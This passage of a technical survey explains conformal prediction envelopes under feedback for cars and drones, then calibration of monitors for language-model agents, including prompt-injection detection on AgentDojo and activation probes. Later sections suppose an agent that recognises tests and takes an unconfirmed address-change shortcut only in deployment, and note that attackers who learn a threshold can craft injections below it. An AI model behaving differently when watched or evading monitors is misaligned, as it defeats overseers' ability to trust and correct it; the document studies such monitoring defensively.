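| One-time calibration | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 40.4 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| Recalibration | 12.4 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
| Recalibration and retraining | 4.1 | 1.5 | 97.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

With two vehicles, one-time calibration produced regions that were far too wide, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three, the regions were far too narrow. An engineer therefore can't assume that ignoring the feedback is cautious.

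The paper reports that success rates improved by up to 9.6 percent, a relative increase from 88.5 to 97.0 percent (8.5 percentage points) with three vehicles. The version that achieved this also retrained the predictor in every round. Recalibration alone greatly reduced exits but did not raise the success rate above that of one-time calibration.

The theory guarantees safety only at the fixed point, not in the rounds before it. With two vehicles and recalibration alone, the first round after calibration had no collisions, but the second, which a real fleet would have to drive through, had collisions in 6.5 percent of runs and an exit rate of 16.6 percent. With three vehicles, the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past their stopping point, which they take as a sign that the fixed point is unstable.

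### Adding a margin for the next change

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim for coverage in every round, including those before convergence. They start with a radius known to be safe, such as 2 meters, and add a margin to each new threshold to allow for how the surroundings react to the next policy.

In each round j, the car follows a fixed plan, a sequence of control inputs, in n independent episodes. Calibration on these gives a threshold $q_j$ that is valid for the current plan. Now imagine the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meeting the car under a different plan. The method assumes a known constant β such that the pedestrian's position at any time changes by at most β times the largest change in the control inputs. The largest distance from the predicted path then also changes by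 at most this amount. The next radius is therefore wide enough if

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\|\pi(r_{j+1})-\pi(r_j)\| .$$

The new radius appears on both sides because the engineer needs it to compute the new plan. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality, running the planner for each candidate. A quicker one uses a second constant, $L_U$, which limits how much the plan changes per meter of radius. With κ = β$L_U$, it is enough that $r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa|r_{j+1}-r_j|$. For κ < 1, the smallest solution is

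$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}\ \text{ if } q_j\le r_j, \qquad r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa}\ \text{ if } q_j>r_j .$$

The next table applies the first formula to the pedestrians for whom T(r) = 1 − 0.25r, with κ = 0.5 and no sampling error. All radii are in meters.

| Round | Radius used, no margin | Radius needed | Radius used, with margin | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
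| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The tube is too narrow in rounds 1 and 3 without a margin, but adding one makes it always wide enough, and it still approaches 0.8 meters.

The formal guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration episodes of round j, the next pedestrian stays inside the new tube with probability at least 1 − α. Here δ is an error probability, not the factor from the convergence proof. If the planner also finds a route that avoids the tube, the car keeps its safety distance with the same probability.

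This holds for each round separately. Over 20 rounds with δ = 0.05, the error probabilities add up to 1, so the theorem doesn't exclude a failure in at least one round. For 95 percent confidence in all 20 rounds, the engineer needs δ = 0.0025.

### How many episodes each round needs

To get a guarantee for the calibration set in hand, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace α by a smaller working level,

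$$\bar\alpha=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

and use the score with rank $\lceil n(1-\bar\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the working level is positive only if n is at least 150, so with fewer episodes the method allows no threshold at all. With exactly 150, the threshold is the largest score. With 500, the working level is 0.045 and the threshold is the 478th smallest score. With δ = 0.0025, the minimum rises to 300 episodes per round.

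Much of this conservatism comes from the correction, which is the loose exponential bound from the first section. Under the Beta law, 95 percent confidence in 90 percent coverage takes 29 episodes instead of 150, and with 500 episodes the threshold can be the 462nd smallest score. The proof works with any threshold that has the stated confidence, so an engineer could use the Beta law instead and get a narrower tube with the same guarantee.

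### Where the sensitivity constants come from

The constant β is harder to obtain. The paper derives a formula for it from limits on how strongly the car's next position depends on its controls and how strongly the pedestrian's next position depends on the current positions of both. These effects compound at every step, so β grows exponentially with the length of the drive.

The paper's simulated pedestrian walks at a steady speed and moves away from the car, more strongly the closer the car is. If the two never come within 0.8 meters of each other, the formula gives a β of about 190 for a drive of 50 steps, or five seconds. Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 meters per second throughout the drive moves the car by at most half a meter, yet the margin for this change would be 19 meters. If the two can come arbitrarily close, there is no finite β, because the pedestrian's escape direction can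 flip from one side to the other.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative and suggest instead estimating the constants from the largest changes in plans and trajectories between radii on a grid. If the estimate is too low with probability at most $\delta_\beta$, the confidence in each round falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − $\delta_\beta$.

An engineer can replay the same pedestrian with the same random intentions under two plans in a simulator, but not on a real street. Trying out small radii on a street to measure the reaction would also expose people to policies that may be unsafe. The method therefore suits engineers who have a trustworthy simulator or reliable physical limits on how people move.

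### The two case studies

The first study used the simulated pedestrian, a predictor that ignored the car's influence, and 1,000 episodes per round. With the margin, the radius shrank from its safe starting value to about 0.78, while coverage stayed at or above 90 percent. When the radius was recalibrated without the margin, coverage was near zero in the early rounds and recovered only as the radius settled. Keeping the first threshold, about 0.54, also gave coverage near zero.

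These failures are less dangerous than they sound, because the simulated pedestrian leaves the tube by stepping away from the car. That makes a collision less likely, which is what matters to a planner, although an evaluator would still count the envelope as having failed completely.

In the second study, a drone flew among five others. Each round used 200 calibration episodes, and κ was 0.6. The first threshold was about 1.31 meters and the starting radius was 8 meters, so the update rule set the next round's radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 meters. By round 5 the radius was about 1 meter. The drone's reward for progress toward its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90 percent.

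This study provides little evidence on whether the margin is necessary, because every method tested kept the drone safe in all runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions among similarly cautious drones, so they hardly reacted to the policy changes.

The method calibrates a threshold for each of the five drones and uses the largest. This covers each drone with probability 0.9, but by the union bound it guarantees only a probability of 0.5 that all five are covered at once. Calibrating one threshold on the largest error across the five drones would raise that joint guarantee to 0.9.

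The drone study doesn't satisfy the convergence theorem's requirement that κ < 1/3, but the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on convergence. The requirement comes from rounds in which the radius has to grow, which multiply the bound on its distance from the fixed point by 2κ/(1 − κ). In rounds where the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ < 1. With κ = 0.6 the factors are 3 and 0.75, so a radius that keeps shrinking from a safe start can still converge.

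*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses bounds on how much the scores can change, for groups of agents that share the calibration calculations.

### Coverage at equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study how much data it takes to guarantee coverage at the point where retraining settles. In their setting, people react to a predictor f, which leads to a distribution D(f). A predictor f* is at equilibrium if it has the smallest average loss under the distribution that it causes. The strength of the reaction is a number L such that

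$$d_{TV}(D(f),D(g)) \le L\,d(f,g)$$

for any two predictors, where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance and d is a chosen measure of the difference between predictors.

Suppose retraining has produced a predictor within ε of the equilibrium. The engineer deploys it, collects fresh episodes and calibrates the envelope on them. By ordinary conformal prediction, the envelope has coverage of at least 1 − α under the deployed predictor. Moving from the deployed predictor to the equilibrium changes the probability of any event by at most Lε, so coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, coverage drops by at most 2 percentage points.

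The first of these two steps doesn't use L. A strong reaction makes the equilibrium hard to find, but it doesn't prevent valid coverage under the current predictor. This assumes that people react to the predictor and not to the envelope. For the car, the planner's radius is part of the deployed policy, so the engineer has to keep it fixed as well.

### Why L = 1 is a limit in the worst case

For L ≥ 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and a nontrivial envelope in every environment. The proof uses two towns whose pedestrians either cross in front of the car or wait. The predictor is a single number θ, the predicted probability of crossing, and retraining sets θ to the observed frequency. For a tiny number ε, the actual probabilities of crossing are

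$$p_+(\theta)=\min(\theta+\varepsilon,\,1-\varepsilon), \qquad p_-(\theta)=\max(\theta-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon).$$

In both towns, the actual probability changes by no more than θ does, so L = 1. In the first town, people always cross slightly more often than predicted, so retraining raises θ until it reaches 1 − ε, where nearly everyone crosses. In the second town, retraining lowers θ until nearly everyone waits. The only useful envelope is "cross" in the first town and "wait" in the second, and each is almost always wrong in the other town.

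For any θ the engineer tries, the two probabilities differ by at most 2ε. With 1,000 observations and ε = 0.0001, the data look nearly the same in both towns, so no method can reliably choose the right envelope. With more observations, the same argument works for a smaller ε.

The hard pair of towns therefore changes with the amount of data. For any one pair, an engineer with enough observations could tell which town it is. By the theorem, no amount of data suffices for all environments, but some environments with L ≥ 1 can still be covered. For example, the pedestrians with T(r) = 1.8 − 1.25r react so strongly that plain recalibration diverges, yet any fixed radius of at least 0.8 meters covers them.

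The proof also requires that the method's envelope always exclude something, so it does not apply to the method in the first section that chooses at random between a trivial and an empty envelope.

### The cost of data below the limit

For L < 1, the number of observations needed to keep the excess exit probability at a given level grows like $1/(1-L)^2$. This is 4 times as many as with no feedback when L = 0.5, and 100 times as many when L = 0.9.

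To see where the square comes from, suppose pedestrians cross with probability a + 0.9θ. At equilibrium θ equals this probability, so θ = a/(1 − 0.9) = 10a. If a is 0.05, half the pedestrians cross, and if a is 0.06, 60 percent do. Feedback turns a difference of 1 percentage point into one of 10. But at any given θ, the engineer sees only the difference of 1 point, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many observations as detecting a difference of 10.

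Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. They also prove that, under regularity conditions, retraining and then averaging the later predictors achieves it up to logarithmic factors. The bound for their more general algorithm grows like $1/(1-L)^3$.

They also ran simulations with L from 0 to 0.7 and found that it took roughly $107/(1-L)^2+97$ observations to bring the excess exit probability down to 0.02. Because of the constant term, L = 0.5 required about 2.6 times as much data as no feedback (L = 0), rather than the 4 times that $1/(1-L)^2$ alone would give.

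In a test using real credit records and simulated reactions, intervals calibrated on the original data fell well below their 90 percent coverage target as the reactions grew stronger. The new method kept coverage close to 90 percent by using wider intervals.

### What L measures

The value of L is meaningful only relative to the measure d that the engineer chooses. In one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's examples, a bank lends to applicants whose credit score is above some threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a loan changes an applicant's probability of repaying by at most 0.4, and the density of applicants at any score is at most 3. Raising the threshold by 0.01 then affects at most 3 percent of applicants and changes the distribution by at most 0.012, so L = 1.2. If the bank measures scores from 0 to 1,000 instead, the same effect gives L = 0.0012.

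An engineer therefore can't conclude from L < 1 alone that retraining will converge. In the two towns, 1 has a natural meaning because θ and the reaction are both probabilities. For other predictors, a more useful quantity is ρ, the factor by which retraining shrinks the distance to the equilibrium. The paper's sharper algorithm requires ρ = Lβ/γ < 1, where β (unrelated to the pedestrian constant above) and γ describe the curvature of the loss. If the units change, β/γ changes in inverse proportion to L, so ρ stays the same.

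### Lowering a safe threshold step by step

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, also start from a safe setting and reduce it gradually, but they control an average loss and don't need the process to contract. Applied to the tube, their method deploys the current radius $r_{t-1}$, collects n episodes and computes the average loss $\hat R(r)$ that each smaller radius r would have had on them. It then chooses the smallest r for which

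$$\hat R(r)+c+\tau\,(r_{t-1}-r)\le\alpha .$$

Here c allows for sampling error. The last term allows for the reaction, and τ must be at least as large as the actual sensitivity of the loss to the radius.

Suppose the starting radius is 2 meters, α = 0.1, c = 0.03 and τ = 0.2 per meter. Even if no recorded pedestrian came near the edge of the smaller tube, the radius can shrink by at most (0.1 − 0.03)/0.2 = 0.35 meters in one round. The next round uses fresh data from the new radius, so the allowance for the reaction resets to zero. The process stops when a round shrinks the radius too little.

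With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss is at most α at every radius deployed, which is stronger than a separate guarantee for each round. The method also guarantees a minimum final loss, so that the tube doesn't remain needlessly wide. In the example, if c is 0.03 and the radius is between 1 and 2 meters, the engineer needs about 3,700 episodes per round to allow for 20 rounds at 95 percent confidence. The final loss then lies between 0.02 and 0.1.

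The theorem requires a loss that changes continuously with the radius, but the exit indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge. The engineer can instead use a loss that rises from 0 to 1 over the last 10 centimeters inside the edge. This loss is never smaller than the exit indicator, so limiting its average to α also limits the exit probability to α.

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit applications, with simulated applicants who lowered their apparent risk to get automatic approval. The loss counted approved applicants who later fell seriously behind on payments. The measured sensitivity was at most 1.38, and with τ at or above the true value, the method kept the loss below its target of 0.3. Some smaller values of τ also worked, suggesting the bound is conservative. But the engineer has to choose τ before knowing the reaction, and the guarantee doesn't hold if τ is too small.

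### Reactions and drift at the same time

People's behavior may also change for reasons unrelated to the car, such as the start of the school year. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of change in one framework and analyzes when repeated retraining can keep up with a moving equilibrium.

When feedback is strong, even slow drift can leave the radius far from its fixed point. If each round of recalibration multiplies the radius's distance to the fixed point by ρ, and the fixed point moves by v per round, the radius eventually lags behind by up to v/(1 − ρ). With v = 3 centimeters, the lag is at most 4 centimeters for ρ = 0.25 but can reach 30 centimeters for ρ = 0.9.

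The margins above don't include this drift. An engineer who expects the needed radius to grow by up to 3 centimeters between rounds, whatever the car does, has to add 3 centimeters to every new radius. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need this estimate, but it would correct the tube only after pedestrians had left it.

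## Envelopes for language-model agents

The delivery company may also use an agent based on a large language model to answer its customers. The agent reads a complaint about a missing parcel, looks up the order, checks the tracking record, issues a refund and writes a reply. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trajectory as an instruction followed by a series of thoughts, actions and observations. An action is usually a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, and the observation is the result. The number of calls may vary from four for one complaint to forty for another.

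The trajectories of language-model agents have no natural distance between them. Two robot positions can be 1.4 meters apart, but there is no comparable measure of the difference between a refund and a replacement parcel, and two replies can share few words and still mean the same thing. There is therefore no predicted path to put a tube around. The rank argument doesn't require a tube, only a rule, fixed in advance, that turns each episode into a number.

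A program can check whether a given episode belongs to the resulting envelope, but no one can draw the envelope or list its contents. The check is enough for an evaluator but less useful to a planner, because it is hard to prepare for a set of conversations that no one can list.

### What to score

A simple score measures how rare the agent's tool calls are. The engineer counts how often each tool follows each of the others in older episodes. Suppose that after looking up an order, the agent checks the tracking record 60 percent of the time and changes the customer's address one time in 500. A call's rarity is one divided by its frequency, so the address change has a rarity of 500. An episode's score is the rarity of its rarest call, and the envelope contains all episodes without very rare calls.

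*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate profile of normal calls. In its example, a clinic's assistant normally looks up symptoms and analyzes the patient's description before it recommends any departments, so recommending orthopedics first breaks the learned order. A second check looks for mismatched meanings, such as an ear, nose and throat appointment for foot pain. The method needs only the calls and responses that pass through a gateway, so it works even if the operator can't see the agent's prompts or reasoning.

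A yes-or-no rule like this makes a poor nonconformity score. If 10 of 200 calibration episodes break the rule, a 95 percent envelope has to admit rule-breaking episodes, which means it admits every episode. A score that counts violations or measures rarity allows finer thresholds.

Resource use is even simpler to score. The envelope might contain all episodes with at most 38 calls, or all that cost less than two dollars. These totals can only grow during an episode, so an alarm can go off as soon as one exceeds its limit. A planner can also use this envelope to set a budget. But the totals don't reflect what the calls do, so an agent can delete a database with a single cheap call and stay inside the envelope.

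A learned failure score comes from a second model that estimates from the trajectory whether something has gone wrong. TrajAD is a small language model trained on about 60,000 trajectories, half normal and half with a deliberately inserted fault, such as a wrong tool or a pointless loop. On held-out trajectories, its F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms into one number, was 81.8 percent. The best model without this training reached 70.4 percent. TrajAD also identified the first faulty step in 53.8 percent of cases, while no model without this training exceeded 10 percent. TraceAegis reached F1 scores of 93 and 96 percent in two scenarios, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal episodes.

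These figures have no coverage guarantee, and an operator can't predict the number of false alarms from an F1 score on a benchmark. An engineer can add the guarantee by scoring fresh ordinary episodes and setting the threshold by rank. TrajAD outputs its verdict as text, so the score could be the probability it assigns to the word "anomaly".

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative, the agent's own stated confidence, on four models in tasks of up to 50 steps. It didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

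The last option is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The envelope then contains the episodes in which the probe never flagged the activations as suspicious. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the model computes its activations from the text it receives, so they can't contain information that the full text lacks. They may still make the information in the text easier to extract. In Gao's test, reading the activations added no measurable delay to a single request.

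### A threshold from 200 episodes

Suppose the engineer uses the rarity score and has 200 logged episodes that played no part in counting the frequencies. With α = 0.05, the threshold has rank

$$k=\lceil 201\times 0.95\rceil=\lceil 190.95\rceil=191 ,$$

so it is the 191st smallest of the 200 scores. If that score is 250, the envelope contains every episode in which no call was rarer than one in 250. An exchangeable new episode stays inside with probability at least 191/201, or 95.02 percent. Because the score is a maximum over steps, the monitor can raise an alarm at the first call that exceeds the threshold.

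By the Beta law from the first section, coverage varies between sets of 200 independent episodes with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An engineer who wants 95 percent confidence that the envelope covers at least 95 percent of future episodes should use the 196th score instead.

A call that never occurred in the older episodes has infinite rarity. If ten or more of the 200 episodes contain such a call, the threshold is also infinite and the envelope is trivial. The engineer then needs to count calls over more episodes or group similar tools together.

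Long episodes also have more chances to exit. Suppose each call in an ordinary episode has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. An episode with four calls then has a 2 percent chance of exiting, and one with forty calls has an 18 percent chance. The average exit rate over all episodes can still be 5 percent, but customers with complicated complaints will set off most of the false alarms. Separate thresholds for simple and complicated complaints would reduce this imbalance, if the engineer can tell them apart at the start.

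### When each step has its own guarantee

Some agents run several models in sequence, each calibrated separately. Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample that a trajectory can be miscalibrated even when every step is calibrated, just as coverage at each second didn't determine coverage of a whole drive.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies this problem for agents that inspect network traffic. A first step classifies a connection as normal or as one of four kinds of attack, and a second step names the variant of the attack. Each step returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one. If the steps miss with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both miss together with probability $q_{12}$, then

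$$P(\text{at least one miss}) = p_1+p_2-q_{12} .$$

The union bound leaves out the overlap $q_{12}$. With a 5 percent miss rate at each of the two steps, it bounds the probability of at least one miss at 10 percent. If the misses always happened together, the true probability would be 5 percent.

For three or more steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair from the sum of the miss rates does not always give an upper bound. Suppose three steps all miss on the same 5 percent of episodes. Their miss rates add up to 15 percent and the three overlaps also add up to 15 percent, which leaves zero. Li instead uses David Hunter's 1976 bound, which subtracts only enough overlaps to link all the steps without forming a loop. Subtracting the overlap of steps 1 and 2 and that of steps 2 and 3, for example, gives 15 − 10 = 5 percent. The bound is valid because each added step contributes at most the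 misses that it doesn't share with the earlier step it is linked to.

However much data an engineer has, knowing how often each pair of steps misses together isn't enough to determine exactly how often at least one step misses. Li constructs two cases in which each of three steps misses in half of episodes and each pair misses together in 27 percent. At least one step misses in 73 percent of episodes in one case and in 96 percent in the other.

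An engineer who can see every step's score on the same calibration episodes can avoid these bounds. PASC, a 2026 method that Li attributes to V. Kotte, takes the largest score over all steps and calibrates it once, as in the maximum-score approach for robots. Li's method is for steps that come from different vendors and return only a pass or fail result.

It takes a lot of data to establish that two steps' misses overlap. If both steps miss in the same episode with probability q₁₂, the engineer needs about 3/q₁₂ labeled episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one joint miss. For a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 3,000 episodes.

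### What the security agents achieved

Li tested six open language models on two public datasets and split the permitted miss rate of 10 percent evenly between the steps. The calibration sets contained 500 connections for one dataset and 150 for the other. On average across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the label sets contained both correct labels for 92.7 percent of connections. The lowest figure was 89.4 percent, which is within the normal variation between calibration sets.

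On one dataset, the two steps' misses were almost independent, and 9.8 percent of connections had at least one miss, close to the union bound of 10 percent. On the other dataset, 4.8 percent did. Overlapping misses account for only about 2 points of the gap between 4.8 and 10 percent. The rest arose because each step's miss rate was below its limit.

The label sets almost always contained one label or none. The models were so accurate that a 95 percent target for each step made the method reject answers, most of which were right. When Li replaced the first step's set with the most likely label, average coverage rose to 94.3 percent, but this version has no coverage guarantee.

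In an earlier version of the experiment, the second label was another name for the first, and the misses had an average correlation of 0.78. With a separate second task, the average fell to 0.30. The remaining correlation seems to come from connections that are hard for every model. On the dataset where that correlation was substantial, it was 0.51 whether one model handled both steps or two different models did, so using a different model for each step would not make the misses more independent.

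Li also audited the pipelines directly by counting the connections on which either step missed. With 3,500 audited connections for one dataset and 1,376 for the other, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate averaged 8.6 percent. With 397 and 109, it averaged 12.4 percent, worse than the 10 percent from the union bound. A bound assembled from separate audits of the steps and their overlap was 9.9 percent even with the larger samples, so most of the improvement over the union bound came from auditing both steps together.

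These results concern whether a set contains the correct label, not what an agent will do when it chooses its own actions. The customer-service agent has no correct label for each call. It also has no fixed number of steps, so the engineer can't divide α evenly in advance. The engineer could give half of α to the first call, a quarter to the second, and so on, but with α = 0.05 the tenth call would then need at least 20,479 calibration episodes, compared with 19 for the maximum score.

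### Monitors that read internal activations

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates a monitor for robots that follow written instructions. The monitor reads the internal activations from which the robot's model produces each action. It learns from runs labeled only as successes or failures, with no mark of when a failure began. Training pushes the monitor's highest score in a failed run above its highest score in a successful one, and raises the scores after the sharpest increase above those before it.

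The researchers calibrated an upper limit for the score on successful runs, then tested the monitor on unseen tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. With a real robot arm, it was 91 percent for one set of unseen tasks and 97 percent for another. In a simulated benchmark, it fell from 86 percent on familiar tasks to 71 percent on unseen ones.

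These figures average over permitted false alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25 percent, which would be high for a robot that works all day. They also combine both kinds of error, so they don't show directly whether the false alarm limit held on unseen tasks. The authors acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately for unseen tasks, and argue that successful runs had similar scores on familiar and unseen tasks.

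Gao ran harder tests of activation monitors for language models. The main one used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in tool-call results. After the agent receives such a result, the monitor reads the agent's activations and predicts whether the agent will carry out the hidden instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times.

Gao counts false alarms per case, not per attempt, because an alarm on any attempt means an operator has to review the whole case. A monitor with a 5 percent false alarm rate per attempt would have a 40 percent rate over ten independent safe attempts. Each case's calibration score is therefore the largest score among its safe attempts. Gao uses the Beta distribution to set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within a chosen limit with 95 percent confidence. This requires at least 59 independent cases for a 5 percent limit and 29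 for a 10 percent limit.

The table also includes the tasks of recognizing high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model will refuse a request. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms | Caught, 10% limit | False alarms |
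|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.94 | 50% | 1.0% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Refusal | 0.93 | 72% | 1.8% | 78% | 8.7% |
| Hidden instruction, activations at last word fragment | 0.80 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| Hidden instruction, average activations | 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The monitor in the last row ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5 percent false alarm limit it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a strict false alarm limit allows only the highest ones. A few safe cases with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the unsafe cases.

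Scarce calibration data also reduced detection. For high-stakes requests, Gao had 69 independent calibration examples, so the 5 percent limit required using the largest score as the threshold. On average, such a threshold falsely flags only about 1.4 percent of new examples. With more data, Gao could have used a lower threshold and caught more.

The 18.7 percent false alarm rate in the third row has a different cause. Gao calibrated the monitor on 100 safe cases, and the threshold should have kept false alarms below 10 percent, but the monitor raised an alarm on 14 of 75 safe test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, this many alarms would have had a probability of about 0.2 percent. Both sets came from the same benchmark and used the same agent, but they involved different user tasks.

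The test had two fewer unsafe cases than Gao had required in advance, so its detection rates are rough estimates. A further test with a web-browsing agent had only 23 independent calibration examples, so no finite threshold could guarantee either limit, and the monitor raised no alarms.

### Keeping the part before the first error

An engineer who has labeled examples of failures can limit missed errors instead of false alarms. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) does this for reasoning traces, the steps a language model writes to work out an answer.

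CROP uses a scoring model to estimate how likely each step in a trace is to be wrong. It keeps only the steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold, and it fails if annotators marked any of the kept steps as wrong. Raising the threshold never shortens the kept part, so it cannot remove an error from it. CROP can therefore use conformal risk control to choose the largest acceptable threshold, whereas the standard version chooses the smallest acceptable setting. With 200 calibration traces and α = 0.05, a threshold is acceptable if it causes at most nine failures on those traces. For a new trace exchangeable with them, the probability that the kept part contains a marked error is then at most 5 percent.

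Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a method that keeps or discards whole traces, at the same α. CROP kept 97.2 percent of the steps in arithmetic problems and 81.6 percent in school mathematics problems, while the other method kept 95.8 and 77.9 percent. They then gave the kept steps to four language models and asked them to finish the solution. With CROP, the models gave more correct answers than with the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and problem set, by up to 5.5 percentage points. They gave slightly fewer in the other three.

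The 5 percent applies to all traces, including those without errors. If 20 percent of traces contain an error, up to a quarter of those may still contain one after CROP has shortened them. Cheung and colleagues left out one problem set because only 1.8 percent of its traces had errors. At α = 0.05, CROP kept every trace in that set in full and still met the guarantee. An engineer therefore has to choose α well below the share of traces that contain errors.

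The engineer could use CROP to decide how much of the customer-service agent's episode to keep after something goes wrong. But CROP examines completed traces, and by then the agent may have issued a refund that the customer might not return. To stop the agent in time, the engineer needs a score for each call that depends only on what came before it. People must also label the wrong calls, and the guarantee applies to their labels, including any mistakes.

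### Which episodes are exchangeable with the next one

Every guarantee in this section depends on how closely the calibration episodes resemble those in deployment. Li tested an extreme mismatch by calibrating the first step on one dataset's traffic and applying it to the other's. In all 12 combinations of model and direction, none of the 2,000 test connections had the correct label in its label set.

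One model still ranked the correct label first for 78 percent of them. But the models had been nearly certain about familiar traffic, so calibration set thresholds that only near-certain predictions could meet. In one case a label needed a probability of at least 98.8 percent to enter the set, and no correct label got more than 86.6 percent. In every combination, at least 96 percent of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing any correct labels.

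Changes to the customer-service agent will usually be less drastic. An update to the language model changes the policy. In principle the engineer can reweight old episodes by likelihood ratios, but the ratios multiply over every word the agent writes, so the old episodes soon become useless. Calibrating on new episodes is more practical. An activation probe may need to be recalibrated this way even if the agent's visible behavior stays the same, because the update can change the activations.

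How a new tool affects an envelope depends on the score. If the agent gets a tool for rebooking deliveries and uses it in 30 percent of episodes, all of those episodes will exit an envelope based on rarity, since the tool doesn't appear in the old counts. If the tool instead replaces three older calls with one, episodes get shorter, and an envelope based on the number of calls becomes too wide without producing any exits to alert the engineer.

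The users may also change. Suppose disputes about damage make up 10 percent of complaints, and the agent exits the envelope in 20 percent of these disputes and 3.3 percent of other complaints. The overall exit rate is 5 percent. If disputes rise to 30 percent of complaints before Christmas, the overall exit rate rises to 8.3 percent, although the agent handles each kind of complaint as before. Separate thresholds for disputes and other complaints would prevent this increase.

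Episodes that share context count as one data point. If 200 episodes come from 40 customers who each wrote five times, the engineer can score each customer by the largest of their five scores. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 39th smallest of the 40 scores, and the guarantee covers all five episodes of a new customer at once. An agent that keeps notes from one customer to the next is harder to handle because its whole history is one long record.

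Overlap between training and test data can also make a monitor look better than it is. In the data for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. The results held up without these requests, but that may not be true for other data sets.

Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their text deliberately. The limit on false alarms still applies to ordinary customers, but no guarantee covers the share of attacks the monitor catches, since an attacker who learns the threshold can look for an attack that stays below it.

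The earlier sections' methods for drifting data use only the scores, so they also work for language-model agents. Adaptive conformal inference, for example, can treat each complaint as one round. The studies by Li, Gao, and Cheung and colleagues, and the study on robot monitors, all set their thresholds once.

### When tests differ from deployment

Companies usually test an agent before they let it handle real customers, so the first calibration episodes often come from tests. These tests differ from real complaints in obvious ways, such as using invented names and simulated tools. A language model may detect these signs of a test and behave differently as a result.

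Suppose the agent changes addresses without asking for confirmation on 8 percent of real complaints, but never does so in a test. An envelope calibrated on 200 test episodes excludes this shortcut, so about 13 percent of real episodes fall outside the envelope instead of the 5 percent the guarantee allows. More test episodes wouldn't help, because they would only show more precisely how the agent behaves in tests. Paul and Kuchibhotla's bound limits the loss of coverage, but the engineer can't compute the bound without real episodes.

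The envelope can also be too wide. If testers try to provoke the agent and it takes the shortcut in 10 percent of test episodes, the envelope has to include some of these episodes. Real episodes with the same shortcut may then fall inside the envelope and raise no alarm, so the evaluator doesn't learn about them even though coverage is above 95 percent.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested reduces coverage only if it changes the score. If the agent makes the same calls despite its suspicion, its rarity score stays the same. A probe's score may change with the suspicion itself, so the probe's threshold can be wrong even if the agent behaves identically in tests and in deployment.

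The engineer could replay real complaints in a test environment, with the tools' responses copied from old logs. This removes the invented names, but whenever the agent makes a call that isn't in the log, someone has to invent the response. Alternatively, the engineer could calibrate on the first real episodes, while employees approve each refund before it goes out. The agent may behave more carefully if it knows about the approval step, so the engineer should hide that step from it or keep the step after calibration.

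## Testing an envelope before and during use

The guarantees described so far depend on assumptions about drift, likelihood ratios or people's reactions, which an engineer can rarely verify. But anyone who can run the agent again can test a finished envelope directly, without conformal theory.

### Counting exits from a frozen envelope

The engineer freezes the agent's policy and the envelope, runs M fresh, independent episodes and counts the exits. If the true exit rate is e, the count follows a binomial distribution. After k exits, the upper bound on the exit rate is the largest e that satisfies

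$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{M}{j}e^{j}(1-e)^{M-j}\ \ge\ \beta ,$$

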